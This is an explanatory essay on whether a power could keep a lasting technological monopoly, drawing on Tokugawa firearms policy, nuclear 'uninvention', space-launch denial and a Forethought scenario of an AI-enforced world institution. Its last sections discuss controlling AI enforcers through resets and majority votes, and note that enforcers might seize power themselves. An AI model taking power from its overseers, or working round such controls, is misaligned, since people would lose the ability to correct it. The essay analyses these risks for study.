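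### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is often cited as the longest case of a closed country holding back a weapon. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, came to power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war in which armies used guns on a large scale. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, claimed in a 1979 book that the Japanese then gave up guns for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews called this history's one successful instance of "turning back the clock".

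The shoguns restricted firearms. Officials had to approve orders placed with the main gunsmiths. Some of these gunsmiths received a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they would not sell guns elsewhere. Guards on the roads to the shogun's capital looked for smuggled weapons, and the government limited foreign trade to a few ports. In Sakai, a major gunmaking town, production fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by 1700.

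But an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto, 2018), an article that shares its main title with Perrin's book, reports that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account because the archives contradict it. Villagers kept guns for hunting and to protect their crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain, a regional lord's territory, had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had only 200. After an uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639.

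In Tokugawa Japan, the use of guns against people declined. Enomoto attributes this partly to harsh punishment. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and protesting villagers also had an unwritten understanding that they would not shoot at each other. Because many potential challengers already had guns, Tokugawa Japan is a better example of restraint than of technology denial.

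Japan's guns hardly improved. The Japanese knew about flintlocks by 1643, but their gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, which need a burning cord to fire. This did little harm until a better-armed foreign power took an interest in Japan. The threat from the American fleet that arrived in 1853 made the old restrictions too dangerous to keep, so the shogun let the regional lords rearm to help defend the country. In 1868, an alliance led by two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate with the help of imported Western weapons.

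A foreign occupier later disarmed the Japanese much more thoroughly. After the Second World War, the Allies ordered the government to collect civilian weapons, and by the end of March 1946 it had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 swords. Some people buried their weapons instead. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the occupation. The episode suggests that a power with no armed rival in a territory can disarm the population quickly, though not completely.

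### Whether people could forget a technology

A monopoly would be easier to keep if nobody outside it remembered how to build the technology. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology, argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in this way. Textbooks would preserve the physics, but bomb designers' tacit knowledge would be lost when they died unless they trained successors. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the argument, MacKenzie suggests that a break of about two generations might be enough. Later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

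The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos shows how much practical work the physicists had overlooked. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former employees of nuclear weapons laboratories. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they report that designers still relied on human judgement even though their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and many were retiring.

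Their third kind of evidence is that other countries had difficulty copying the bomb. Even with a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. But the Soviet project was also short of uranium, which weakens this example.

MacKenzie accepts three limits to the argument. People trying to reinvent the bomb would know from earlier programs how hard the task was, they could learn related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and they might find an easier way to make a crude bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore argues that lasting disarmament requires governments to dismantle the materials and institutions behind the weapons as well as let the skills fade. Losing these skills would probably give an enforcer more time to detect a new program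 but would not prevent one permanently.

It also suits suppressing a technology better than hoarding it, because a ruler who hoards a technology needs people who can still make it work. AI would remove much of this difficulty, since a stored model keeps its abilities without practice. Forethought points out that computers can correct errors in stored data, so a file could stay accurate for millions of years if the holder kept copies in many places.

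AI models are harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons, because a challenger's hidden copy of a model would keep its abilities, whereas a retired bomb designer's skills would be lost within a lifetime. Chipmaking skills are more likely to die out than the models, so after a few generations a challenger with a perfect copy might have no working chips and nobody who knew how to make them.

### Division and stagnation

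Rulers usually need many other people to enforce their controls, and those people have interests of their own. Tokugawa lords applied the shogun's weapon rules differently from one domain to another. The members of CoCom, the Cold War export committee, disagreed about how much to sell to communist countries. A challenger may need only one enforcer to make an exception. If ten governments each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects is almost 5 per cent. At that rate, the monopoly has an even chance of ending within about 14 years.

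Success can also weaken a monopoly. Without rivals, a ruler has less reason to pay for research, replace old equipment or check whether the controls still work. This is dangerous if somebody else keeps improving the technology, as Western gunmakers did while Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks.

A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign competitors, but domestic technology could still undermine the monopoly. Centrifuges, for example, became harder to control as ordinary industry improved. If the holder stopped improving its AI, challengers would have a fixed level of capability to match. If it continued, it might discover cheaper methods that made its older models easier to reproduce. The holder could also try to stop progress in ordinary computing, but it would then have to police far more research and give up the benefits of that research.

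### Control of access to space

A group that left Earth could build chip factories beyond the reach of inspectors. Forethought therefore expects that a dominant power would need to stop others from settling space, building weapons of mass destruction, or creating an institution of comparable strength. If many independent groups left in different directions, it might never be possible to bring them back under common control.

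Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by being the first to claim the solar system's resources. Those resources might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

SpaceX already launches nearly 80 per cent of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed how the company's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* finds it unlikely, but not impossible, that China will overtake the United States in annual launches. But even a country with a 99 per cent share would have to stop its rivals' rockets to keep them out, because a rival might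 need only a few launches to set up a base and could build the rest there.

A monopolist could try to block rivals' launches by filling low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that existing debris would destroy about one in two million rockets passing through. After a severe chain of accidental collisions, about 78 per cent of rockets would still get through, raising the cost of each successful launch by 28 per cent. Deliberately spreading millimetre-sized fragments would be more effective. Under the note's pessimistic assumptions, 10,000 tonnes of fragments would cause an average of 1.7 fatal collisions per unshielded rocket, so about 18 per cent would survive.

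However, rivals could add shielding, and the holder would have to keep replacing debris that fell back to Earth. Debris also spreads around the planet, so the holder could not block only its rivals' routes. The holder would need a self-sufficient settlement in space before creating the debris, or it would trap itself as well.

Shooting down rockets would be more selective. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that militaries have probably considered how to hit missiles while still climbing. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes an American plan to do this from space, though the interceptors are not yet in orbit. A similar system might be able to hit a rival's space rockets.

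The rival could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, blinding them with lasers, or attacking the holder's launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher who appeared on the podcast, expects that the United States will develop the ability to shut rivals out of space but won't use it.

### If one power held the world

Forethought makes the strongest case that such a monopoly could last. It imagines an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, with AI systems that can do any human job. Loyal AIs would far outnumber everyone else, so the institution could easily watch anyone capable of building a rival. It could store copies of itself around the world and keep energy supplies that did not depend on sunlight, in case a disaster filled the sky with dust. Forethought concludes that the institution could survive for at least millions of years, but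 does not say that anyone is likely to build it.

Foreign governments would no longer threaten the ruling power. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that it would still meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". That is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but competition that distant would do little to help a challenger on Earth.

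Stagnation would matter less to a monopoly without foreign rivals, and might even help it last. Forethought suggests that an institution could halt technological progress to avoid situations its original goals did not cover. But if it halted progress too soon, it might be unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Cheap technology would remain a danger. If people could train dangerous models at home, the monopoly holder would have to watch everyone with a computer. AI might make that surveillance affordable, but a single missed copy of a model could still spread.

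AI would have its largest effect on division among the enforcers, because AI enforcers need not have families, careers or regional loyalties. Forethought proposes resetting them often to a tested state and having many copies vote on difficult decisions. If nine copies each independently made the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time. But if the copies all shared a flaw, they would make the same mistake and the vote would not help.

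The case also depends on making AI reliably loyal, which nobody yet knows how to do. If the enforcers took power for themselves, they might still keep the technology from other people, but the ruler would have lost it too. Even perfectly loyal enforcers would not settle disputes among the people who command them. A faction could share the technology to win allies, or a later ruler could decide to end the monopoly. To rule this out, the founders would have to give the AI orders that nobody, including themselves, could change, and Forethought accepts that perhaps almost no one would be willing to do that.
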